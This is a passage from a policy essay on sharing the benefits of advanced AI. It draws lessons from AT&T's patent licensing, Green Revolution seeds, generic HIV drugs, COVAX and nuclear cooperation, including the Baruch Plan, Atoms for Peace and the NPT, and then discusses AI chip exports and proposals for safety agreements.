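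In a longer working paper with the same title, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) put the increase at 17% over about five years. It was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, established companies. Four companies that already had licensing arrangements with AT&T did not cite its patents more often than before, so the increase probably did not come from these fields growing for some other reason. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) reports that the extra patents were worth up to $5.8 billion.

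Nearly all the extra inventions came from outside the telephone business, because the free licences were useful only to companies that could sell what they made. Anyone could now use AT&T's patents to make a better telephone, but AT&T's operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones.

AT&T had already been more generous with the transistor, the tiny switch inside every computer chip, which Bell Labs invented in 1947. It wanted to placate the government during the lawsuit, and its engineers hoped to learn from other companies' improvements. From 1952 a company could buy a licence for $25,000, credited against future royalties. That April more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day course on how transistors worked and how to make them. Sony, then a struggling young company, took a licence in 1953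 and later sold more than 1.5 million pocket radios.

Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that inventions based on the transistor patents jumped after 1952 but did not rise further when AT&T cut its royalties. Companies that attended the training increased their patenting the most relative to their usual level, although companies that did not attend accounted for most of the total. The licence and the teaching seem to have mattered more than the exact royalty rate.

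AT&T also kept doing research after it lost the income from its old patents. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because regulators allowed AT&T a steady return on its investments and it could still charge for new patents. An AI company that had to give away its best current model might well spend less on the next one.

### Seeds that farmers could copy

In the Green Revolution, new varieties of wheat, rice and other crops greatly increased harvests in poor countries from the 1960s onwards. Foundations and governments paid for the breeding at international research centres, starting with a rice institute in the Philippines in 1960 and a wheat and maize centre in Mexico in 1967. The donors wanted to prevent hunger, and the American government also hoped to prevent communist revolutions.

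The centres worked on a scale that poor countries could not match. Around 1960 India's national rice programme made no more than a few dozen crosses between varieties each year, while breeders at the rice institute soon averaged more than 2,500. The centres put the results in the public domain. Farmers could save seed and pass it to their neighbours, so the new varieties could spread even where governments did little.

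In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) estimated the effect of modern crop varieties in 90 developing countries. They compared crops for which breeders had released modern varieties with crops that did not yet have them, then used the mix of crops each country grew beforehand to work out how much it stood to gain. The new varieties raised yields of food crops by 44% between 1965 and 2010. A ten-year delay would have left average income in these countries 17% lower in 2010 and cost about $83 trillion in total, thousands of times the cost of the research.

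The income estimate is less certain than the yield estimate because it holds only if countries growing a lot of wheat and rice would not have got richer faster than others anyway. Some of them were reforming their economies in the same decades. But even a tenth of the estimated gain would be a very large return on public research.

Critics point out that the new varieties did best with irrigation and fertiliser, so farmers who could afford these tended to gain first. Heavy pumping has since lowered the water table in places such as the Indian state of Punjab, and farm chemicals have polluted rivers and wells. But Gollin and colleagues found that higher yields reduced the land used for farming.

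Much of Africa gained little at first. It had less irrigated land, and many Africans relied on crops such as cassava and sorghum, for which improved varieties came later and raised yields less. Free seed helped farmers little if nobody had bred it for their crops and conditions.

### HIV medicines

By 1996 doctors knew that a combination of three drugs could keep people with HIV alive. The drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient per year, and most people with HIV lived in African countries where hardly anyone could pay that. Well over a million people a year were dying of AIDS.

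At that time, India granted patents on the process for making a medicine but not on the medicine itself, so Indian companies could legally copy the drugs by using a different process. In February 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered a three-drug combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year. Two months later, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law that made it easier to import cheaper medicines. Donors then set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002 and an American programme, PEPFAR, in 2003. Large, regular orders from both gave generic manufacturers a reason to expand and compete.

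A simple calculation shows why the right to make copies mattered so much. Suppose a company sells a year's treatment for $10,000, spends $350 on making it and donates 20% of the difference:

($10,000 − $350) × 0.2 = $1,930

This donation would treat one more patient for about ten weeks at the company's own price, or five patients for a year at Cipla's. A fund for the poor can therefore achieve far more if someone else is allowed to sell the product cheaply.

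India began granting patents on medicines themselves in 2005, which threatened the supply of cheap copies of newer drugs. In response, Unitaid, an international health agency, set up the Medicines Patent Pool in 2010. The pool negotiates with patent holders for licences that let qualified generic companies supply a list of poorer countries for a small royalty or none. Patent holders give up little by agreeing, because they keep their sales in rich countries, where they make most of their money.

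ViiV Healthcare licensed its HIV drug dolutegravir through the Medicines Patent Pool in 2014, less than a year after American regulators approved it. By 2017 generic companies had agreed to sell a daily pill containing dolutegravir and two other drugs for about $75 a year. In 2023 the Global Fund was paying less than $45 a year for it. More than 30 million people were on HIV treatment at the end of 2024, and yearly deaths from AIDS had fallen by about 70% from their peak in 2004.

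The pool deserves only part of the credit, because Indian companies had brought prices down before it existed. The economists Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found in *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries* that licensing rose sharply once a patent entered the pool, but sales rose much less. A company that takes a licence for a long list of countries may never supply the smallest markets. The lists also leave out some middle-income countries, such as Colombia, which had to issue a compulsory licence to get cheap dolutegravir in 2024.

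Someone still has to pay for cheap medicines. When the United States froze much of its foreign aid in early 2025, some HIV clinics closed even though HIV drugs cost no more than before.

### Why Covid-19 vaccines came late

COVAX was meant to avoid a similar delay with Covid-19 vaccines. The World Health Organization (WHO) and two vaccine-funding bodies, Gavi and CEPI, set it up in 2020, before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Countries would order many candidates together, so that none had to rely on a single one. Richer countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 poorer countries. All would receive doses at roughly the same pace until each had enough for 20% of its people. COVAX planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

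COVAX delivered less than half of that on time. Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers, some of them ordering several times as many doses as they needed, and so were supplied first. COVAX had to raise money before it could place firm orders. It also relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and India held back most exports from March 2021 as its own infections surged. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Some donated vaccines arrived so close to their expiry date that poorer countries turned them down.

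Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, modeled the epidemic in 185 countries and estimated that vaccines prevented about 19.8 million deaths in their first year. If every country had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people, vaccines would have prevented about another 157,000 deaths. If every country had reached WHO's target of 40%, they would have prevented about another 599,000. These estimates are rough because many poor countries record deaths badly, and they assume that health workers could have given the extra doses and that people would have accepted them.

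Several companies tried to share the means of making vaccines, with very different results. In 2020, AstraZeneca licensed its vaccine to the Serum Institute and taught it the process. The institute, which already made more vaccine doses than any other company, produced well over a billion doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its patents during the pandemic, but it did not share its manufacturing process. So Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town working with WHO, had to develop its own version of Moderna's vaccine from public information, and by early 2022 it had made only laboratory batches.

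Another South African company, Aspen, had a factory, trained staff and a licence to sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under its own name. It received no orders, because by 2022 the world had more vaccine than it could use.

### Contracts for the next pandemic

For influenza, WHO had arranged a share of the vaccine in advance through the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which its members adopted in 2011. They were responding to Indonesia's decision in 2007 to stop sending WHO samples of bird flu. Indonesia had learned that a foreign company had used an Indonesian sample to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to get.

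Under the framework, a vaccine manufacturer that wants samples of potentially pandemic flu viruses has to sign a contract with WHO. It must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, reserving at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

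Companies that use WHO's network of flu laboratories also owe a combined $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run when the framework began. WHO spends most of the money on preparing poorer countries and saves the rest for a pandemic. The companies' contributions are far more than the Cali Fund has raised, probably because flu-vaccine companies need the laboratories to keep working.

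The contracts are untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. A government could also stop a company from fulfilling its contract. In 2009 Australia made the vaccine company CSL supply Australians before it exported doses to the United States.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's member states adopted on 20 May 2025, would extend this approach to other diseases. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least half of this share, and WHO could buy the rest at an affordable price.

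However, the agreement cannot take effect until countries settle an annex on how they will share dangerous pathogens and what they will get in return. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to do so. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports a dispute over whether the annex should include complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, which would leave WHO to negotiate the rest with each manufacturer. More than 80 countries had already proposed draft contracts in December 2025. It is reasonable for them to want the terms settled in advance, since a manufacturer would have much more bargaining power if WHO had to negotiate during an emergency.

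The harder dispute is about genetic data. A company can now develop some vaccines from a virus's genetic sequence without receiving a sample. If the sequence is in an open database, the company has little reason to sign anything. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes an African proposal that would keep samples and data with countries or regions. Manufacturers would have to accept terms of access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using the samples or data. The European Union has proposed a different model, also with binding contracts. Scientists need data quickly in an outbreak, so an effective system would have to make companies sign well before one starts.

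In September the negotiators were still discussing basic matters such as the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador told reporters they had made considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). They now aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine companies, left WHO in January 2026.

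### Capacity, skills and a buyer

A shared technology seems to reach people only when a manufacturer has spare capacity, the skills to use the licence, and a buyer. In an emergency, the buyer also has to order before the shortage begins.

| Technology | Could others make more? | Did they have the skills? | Was there a buyer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T's telephone patents | Yes | Yes | Hardly, because AT&T bought from itself | No measurable increase in inventions |
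| Transistor | Yes | Yes, partly from AT&T's course | Yes | A lasting jump in inventions |
| Green Revolution seeds | Yes, with suitable land and water | Research centres did the breeding | Farmers used or sold their own crops | Yields up 44% by 2010 |
| HIV medicines | Yes, in India | Yes | Yes, once donors paid | Price per patient down by more than 99% |
| Covid-19 vaccines through COVAX | Too few factories in 2021 | Only where a company taught the process | Yes, but behind rich countries in the queue | Less than half of the planned doses on time |

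Patents were the main obstacle only for HIV medicines, although they get most of the attention in arguments about sharing technology. Indian companies could already make those drugs and needed only the right to sell them. A patent waiver in early 2021 would have produced little extra Covid-19 vaccine that year, because few idle factories had staff who knew the process. Output might have been much higher if vaccine companies had started teaching it to others in 2020.

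### What poorer countries can use now

Cheap access is the easiest way for most people to benefit from AI itself, and it is already common. OpenAI reported that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. That November, the company made a low-cost subscription free for a year in India.

Faster growth from a low base does not necessarily close the gap. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" had used AI tools in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the rest of the world. The gap had widened by almost one percentage point in six months.

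People also differ in how much they gain once they have access. Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser over WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no clear difference to their businesses. Owners who had been doing well did better with it, while those who had been struggling did roughly a tenth worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. Models have improved greatly since then, but good advice is still hard to follow without money or experience.

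Results were better in a 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Across almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without one. Penda had built the assistant into its medical records and coached its staff to use it. OpenAI had an interest in a good result, and the study did not find a clear improvement in patients' health. Still, the study suggests that a donor should pay for local adaptation and training as well as subscriptions. AT&T  provided similar training when it taught engineers to make transistors.

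### Open-weight models and computing power

A company that releases an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can download and run it. As with free seed, users can copy the model and the company cannot take it back. Rival hosting companies can also offer the same model, as generic manufacturers do with licensed medicines, and push the price down towards the cost of running it. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek, a free Chinese service built on open-weight models, two to four times as much as people elsewhere.

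But a large model needs expensive hardware. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and runs on a good laptop. The largest has 405 billion. At one byte per parameter, it fills 405 gigabytes of memory, so it needs at least six data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most clinics and schools would have to rent such chips and would need a reliable internet connection to use them.

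Open weights also do not give recipients the know-how to build the next model, because a company usually keeps its training data and many of its methods to itself. Recipients can adapt a model to a local language but may still depend on the company for improvements. For some very capable models, the security risks may rule out open release.

Computing power is scarcer in poor countries than AI models are. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. A country that wants technological independence may need its own data centres, but it would also have to find electricity, engineers and enough work to keep the chips in use. If the aim is better schools or clinics, renting capacity abroad will usually help more people for the same money.

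### Whether markets will spread AI without help

Dennis and colleagues take seriously the possibility that benefit sharing will be unnecessary. Software spreads more easily than physical technology, and developing countries are attractive markets because their populations and incomes are growing. The largest AI companies already offer their systems in most of the world. Mobile phones spread across Africa mainly because companies could profit from selling them, which is an encouraging precedent.

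This is probably right about basic AI assistants for people who already have a phone and an internet connection. Companies want these customers and can earn money from them through advertising or cheap subscriptions. A donor who subsidised such assistants would mostly pay for something people were about to get anyway, and would do better to spend the money on internet access for those who have none.

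Markets are less likely to provide the most capable systems to people who cannot pay much. Supplying ordinary software to one more user costs almost nothing, but an AI system that works for hours on a difficult problem uses a lot of computing power each time. Companies also have little reason to test a medical assistant in a language whose speakers are mostly poor. Breeders were slow to improve cassava and sorghum even with public funding, and nobody expected private companies to do it.

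Competition will matter too. HIV medicines became cheap only after several companies, rather than just the patent holder, were free to sell the same drug. If a few companies own the best models and also control the phones and office software through which people use AI, free access to an older model may do as little for competition as free access to AT&T's telephone patents did.

### Reserving a share of computing power in advance

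Computing power could become scarce, as vaccines did. If AI systems can do most valuable work, rich companies and governments will try to buy as much use of them as possible, and prices may jump. A distributor with $10 billion a year to spend on AI for schools and clinics could buy only a third as much if the price tripled. A contract for a fixed share of capacity would protect it from such an increase.

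A Windfall Clause could therefore include a commitment modelled on the influenza contracts. Each signatory might reserve, say, 2% of the computing power it uses to serve customers, and offer it to the distributor at cost once its profits pass the first threshold. The distributor should be able to take the cash value instead, because people may need food or medicine more than AI. The distributor should also use a little of the capacity every year, so that schools and clinics have working systems and trained staff before any shortage.

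The contract should require the signatory to provide this capacity in at least two countries, since one government could forbid exports, as India did with vaccines. It should also guarantee access to the same models the company sells to its best customers. Otherwise the company could meet its obligation with an obsolete system, much as some vaccines reached poor countries just before they expired.

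## Sharing a technology that can also become a weapon

A company that gives a distributor its best AI models may also be helping people design weapons. Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear energy since 1945. A reactor that produces electricity also produces plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs.

### An international owner for the dangerous plants

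In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, asked five men to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency in Tennessee, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. People usually call the result the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own or lease the world's uranium, run every plant that could make bomb material and do all the research on nuclear explosives. They rejected the simplest idea, a ban on the bomb enforced by inspectors, because they thought inspectors who only policed the industry would soon know too little to recognise new dangers. The Carnegie Endowment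 (2005) explains that the plan would have simplified inspection, because a government with its own enrichment plant would plainly be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

Countries and companies could do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine or running small research reactors. They could also run large power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which has a substance added to make it hard to use in a bomb. But the Authority's own plants would have to make that fuel, and would generate about as much electricity as the reactors using it, so the Authority would own about half of all atomic power.

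Denaturing works for uranium but turned out not to work for plutonium. In 1962 the United States exploded a bomb made with the kind of plutonium that ordinary power reactors produce. Barnard and colleagues had, however, expected the boundary between safe and dangerous work to move, and wanted the Authority to keep reviewing it.

In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States, and other countries could rely only on American good intentions. The Authority would therefore spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. It could not defend a plant against the host country's army, but if one government seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs and could respond. This would give host countries a share in the technology, though it would also bring more of them close to being able to build a bomb.

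The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten another industrial country's bomb programme from five years to four. The plan left open when the United States would stop making bombs. It included no formula for dividing the benefits, only a promise that the Authority's charter would do so fairly.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

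President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added penalties for breaking the rules. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

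Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying atomic weapons first and working out the controls afterwards. Each country had chosen the order that protected it. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

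*Time* reported that Baruch's own side was irritated too. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked American inflexibility, and by December only Australia and Brazil still supported his demand for an immediate showdown. Even so, the UN commission approved its report at the end of the month by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the plan went no further. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from these years that radical schemes for international control can get broad support. This plan, however, lacked the support of the Soviet Union, the country whose support mattered most.

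Softer terms would probably not have persuaded Stalin to accept the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from his files, reports that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. In August 1945, before anyone had offered him a plan, he had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. That is one man's memory, and Stalin wanted a bomb partly because the Americans had one. But an undefined share of future electricity gave him little reason to go without a weapon that his main rival already had.

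### Atoms for Peace

By the end of 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested atomic bombs, so American secrecy protected much less. On 8 December President Eisenhower presented a smaller proposal, later known as Atoms for Peace, to the United Nations. Governments would contribute uranium and bomb material from their stockpiles to an international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it for medicine, farming and electricity, especially in "power-starved areas". Eisenhower thought this could begin without the worldwide inspection system that earlier talks had stalled over.

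He also hoped that the contributions would begin to shrink the stockpiles available for war, but the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 nuclear warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, adds that the proposal served other American purposes, including drawing public attention away from the atom's military uses.

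The sharing went ahead quickly. Congress relaxed the 1946 Atomic Energy Act in 1954. The following March, according to Argonne National Laboratory, 40 students from 20 countries began a seven-month course there on how reactors work. The laboratory's *Argonne-Led Effort Shrinks Global Nuclear Weapons Risk* (2022) reports that the speech led to hundreds of research reactors built with American uranium and expertise. The one in Léopoldville was among them. The Soviet Union ran a similar programme for its allies, including China and North Korea, so a supplier that asked awkward questions risked losing the customer to its rival.

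Suppliers also became careless about fuel. The first American research reactors abroad ran on low-enriched uranium, but the United States later sent highly enriched uranium, which a country can use directly in a bomb. By the early 1970s it was exporting about 1,200 kilograms a year. If that was 90% uranium-235, it was enough for more than 40 bombs by the measure international inspectors use. Much of it went to close allies, but thieves could have stolen it anywhere. Engineers have been replacing this fuel with safer kinds since the late 1970s. Argonne National Laboratory has helped convert 69 research reactors, and its conversion schedule runs to 2035.

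The benefits were real but different from those Eisenhower had stressed. Nuclear electricity went mostly to countries that were already rich or very large, and Africa still has only one working nuclear power station, in South Africa. Poorer countries gained more from cheaper uses, some of which are no help in building a bomb. In the 1990s, for example, Zanzibar got rid of the tsetse fly, which spreads a deadly cattle disease, by releasing males sterilised with radiation.

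### What nuclear inspectors do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to check that countries did not use its help for military purposes. It did not become the large bank of fissile material that Eisenhower had described, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers, which gave them more influence.

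The agency's safeguards, its system of inspections and accounting, work a little like an audit:

- The government declares how much nuclear material it has at each site.
- Inspectors check the design of the building, count and measure the material, and compare the results with the operator's records.
- Between visits they rely on seals and cameras.
- If material is missing or the government will not cooperate, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

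Inspectors aim to notice promptly if a country diverts enough material for one bomb, which the agency takes to be 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. They cannot physically stop a diversion, but detecting it promptly gives other governments time to react.

For decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked what governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited. Since 1997 the agency has asked countries to accept wider inspections, including of places they have not declared, but accepting them remains voluntary.

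### Two promises in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons when they joined, but they promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. It does not specify how much anyone must share, or with whom. Governments have argued for decades about whether the right includes enriching uranium, as Iran maintains. Röhrlich notes that most nuclear proliferation crises have centred on such disagreements about where peaceful activity ends.

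Article V was more specific but proved less valuable. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and release natural gas from rock. The treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons access to these benefits without discrimination, at a price that excluded the cost of research. The United States carried out 27 tests for such purposes. One left a crater in Nevada about 390 metres wide, and others released slightly radioactive gas that nobody would buy. The Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred explosions, including a few to put out fires at gas wells. No country ever received an explosion under Article V, and the test-ban treaty of 1996, which has not yet taken effect, would ban all such explosions.

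The drafters had written careful pricing rules for a product that hardly anyone wanted. People drafting a Windfall Clause in the 2020s are no better able to guess which AI services will be useful in 2050, which is another reason to let the distributor take cash instead of services.

### India's test and the tighter rules that followed

Canada supplied India with a research reactor that started up in 1960, and the United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to slow its neutrons. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes. Neither supplier secured inspections, because the deal predated the IAEA's safeguards. India then built its own plant to extract plutonium by a method the Americans had declassified. More than a thousand Indian scientists trained in American nuclear facilities.

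On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from the Canadian reactor. India called this a peaceful nuclear explosion, which was awkward for the countries that had recently promised to provide such explosions to others. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not violated it. Canada thought India had broken its promise about the reactor, so it ended nuclear cooperation with India, but it could not take back the plutonium or the training.

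The main supplier countries began meeting in London the next year and published common rules in 1978. A buyer had to accept safeguards on what it bought and rule out using it for any explosion, even for peaceful purposes. Suppliers were to be especially careful about exporting plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. In 1992 the group, known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, also made most sales conditional on safeguards covering all of the buyer's nuclear material.

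Many developing countries complained that a club of sellers was taking back part of what Article IV had promised. The club then weakened its own case in 2008 when, at the urging of the United States, it exempted India from the 1992 condition. India could now import reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. With its large market and good relations with Washington, it had outlasted the penalty.

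### Whether civilian help spread nuclear weapons

Researchers disagree about how typical India's case was. For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. He compared countries year by year, adjusting for factors such as industrial strength and military disputes. Countries that had received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced serious threats. Civilian help trains people and lowers the cost of a bomb, so a government that later feels threatened is more tempted to build one.

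About 80% of the countries that started weapons programmes had received civilian help first. The exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which began before such help was available. The danger of civilian help is smaller than this figure suggests, because by the 1960s nearly every country with any nuclear ambitions had an agreement with somebody, and most recipients never tried to build a bomb. Suppose, for illustration, that help tripled the chance of starting a weapons programme from 0.2% to 0.6% a year. Over twenty years the risk would rise from about 4% to 11%, a serious increase, but 89% of recipients would still not have started a programme.

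In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if the IAEA itself had helped them with the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers everything from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. This suggests that sending such help through an international body does not make it safe. The finding is not a reason to withhold help with cancer treatment or sterile flies, which are not part of the fuel cycle.

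Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), finding that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller accepts that these programmes give a country skills useful for building weapons, but argues that they also draw foreign attention and make sanctions more painful. In the 1970s, for example, the United States was able to stop weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan partly because both needed American help with their power stations.

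| Study | What it compares | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Countries with more or fewer civilian nuclear agreements, 1950–2000 | More help, more weapons programmes, above all in threatened countries |
| Brown and Kaplow | Countries with more or less IAEA assistance, from the early 1970s | Fuel-cycle assistance goes with pursuit of weapons |
| Miller | Countries with and without nuclear energy programmes, 1954–2000 | No significant difference in seeking or acquiring weapons |

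These results conflict less than they seem, because the studies count different things. The agreements Fuhrmann counts include research reactors and training, which can give a country skills and plutonium without making it dependent on foreign suppliers. A power station usually needs imported fuel and parts for decades. Israel, Iraq, Libya and North Korea all sought nuclear weapons without having a nuclear power station.

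None of the studies can fully separate the effect of help from the reasons countries received it. A government that already wanted a bomb had good reason to sign civilian agreements as cover, and suppliers liked to help friends in dangerous places, who had the most reason to want a bomb. Both would make help look more harmful than it was. Suppliers also turned away customers they distrusted, which would make help look safer than it was. Fuhrmann tried to correct for this by modelling the agreements and the weapons decisions together, but such corrections rest on assumptions that nobody can test directly. Only about 30 countries have ever seriously considered nuclear weapons, so reclassifying a few can change a result.

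The kind of help still seems to matter more than the amount. The most worrying kind is help that a government can keep using after it breaks its promises.

### Offering AI in return for safety commitments

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), a later proposal by the Windfall Clause's lead author, adapts Eisenhower's idea to AI. It suggests that the United States and its allies lead a group of countries that make three commitments. They would regulate the most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits with members that would otherwise gain little, and stop non-members from undercutting them. The benefits would compensate countries for the cost of the rules. Members that broke the rules would risk losing access to advanced chips and data centres.

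The group's bargaining power comes from the chip supply chain. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe account for more than 90% of its value. The Americans had no such advantage in 1946, when they could not stop the Soviet Union from mining uranium. The group's advantage may not last, because China is building its own chip industry. A country that dislikes the group's conditions can also download a Chinese open-weight model.

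O'Keefe wants recipients to help design the scheme from the start and to choose among cash, subsidised access, reserved computing capacity and training. Because a recipient could take the chips and models and then leave, he also wants the benefits to strengthen recipients but end if they defect. He does not yet know how to achieve both.

Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* is more specific about the practical choices. A government could offer a narrow medical model instead of a general one, or a general model one to three generations old. It could monitor how people use the model, limit its speed, or provide computing power for running models but not for training them. Justen distinguishes these options from power-sharing, which changes the balance between the two sides, such as by handing over the weights of a leading model or granting a veto over how its owner uses it.

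Small benefits may be enough to persuade a country with no advanced AI of its own to accept safety rules. Justen thinks a rival such as China would want a share of power before it stopped a major programme, since the United States could otherwise accept that concession and keep the technology for itself. Stalin's response to the Baruch Plan supports this. Justen also warns that paying countries to slow down could reward those that first speed up so that they can be paid to stop.

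*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Government AI safety institutes would audit the models, and countries would have to pause development if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. The treaty would need both the United States and China. Scholefield and colleagues call benefit sharing and trade the most promising incentives for joining, but they include neither in their list of provisions. If the negotiators also omitted them, countries would take on firm duties and could only hope for benefits, which is roughly the complaint that developing countries make about Article IV.

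They would also have trouble deciding what counts as dangerous. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Any threshold would need regular revision, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

### Dangerous capabilities and coercion

Sharing advanced AI could help governments and terrorists develop weapons, including biological ones. Dennis and colleagues add that poorer countries might suffer most from an attack, because they have less money to deal with one. Having more developers at the frontier could also increase the pressure to skip safety tests. Dennis and colleagues think these harms could outweigh the benefits.

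They suggest precautions such as letting people use a model through a monitored service and having cloud companies check that customers are not training dangerous models. Each precaution gives the supplier more control over the recipient. Once hospitals and tax offices rely on a foreign AI system, its home government could threaten to switch it off over an unrelated dispute. A leading state could also restrict exports that would otherwise have happened, then present lifting the restriction as a benefit.

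### American chip exports

The United States nearly adopted a system that would have made such bargaining easy. Just before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted every country into three groups. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule covered advanced chips and the weights of advanced models, and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

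Since then the US government has mostly made deals. In July 2025 Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. In November the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with security and reporting conditions. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of somewhat less advanced chips to China case by case, and Trump said the government would take a 25% cut. That month Israel and Qatar joined an American-led framework on AI supply chains within 48 hours of each other, as the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) describes.

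This is closer to the commercial side of Atoms for Peace than to O'Keefe's proposal. The conditions concern who uses the chips and whether they might end up with a rival. They do not require buyers to adopt common rules for developing AI safely. Countries that cannot afford a data centre gain little.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government support useful AI applications abroad, so that fewer countries would feel they needed frontier computing power of their own. This would help poorer countries more than its other recommendations. Nuclear suppliers have similarly long offered reliable fuel in the hope that customers would not build enrichment plants. The offer works only if customers believe that the supply will continue.

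### Fuel runs out and model weights do not

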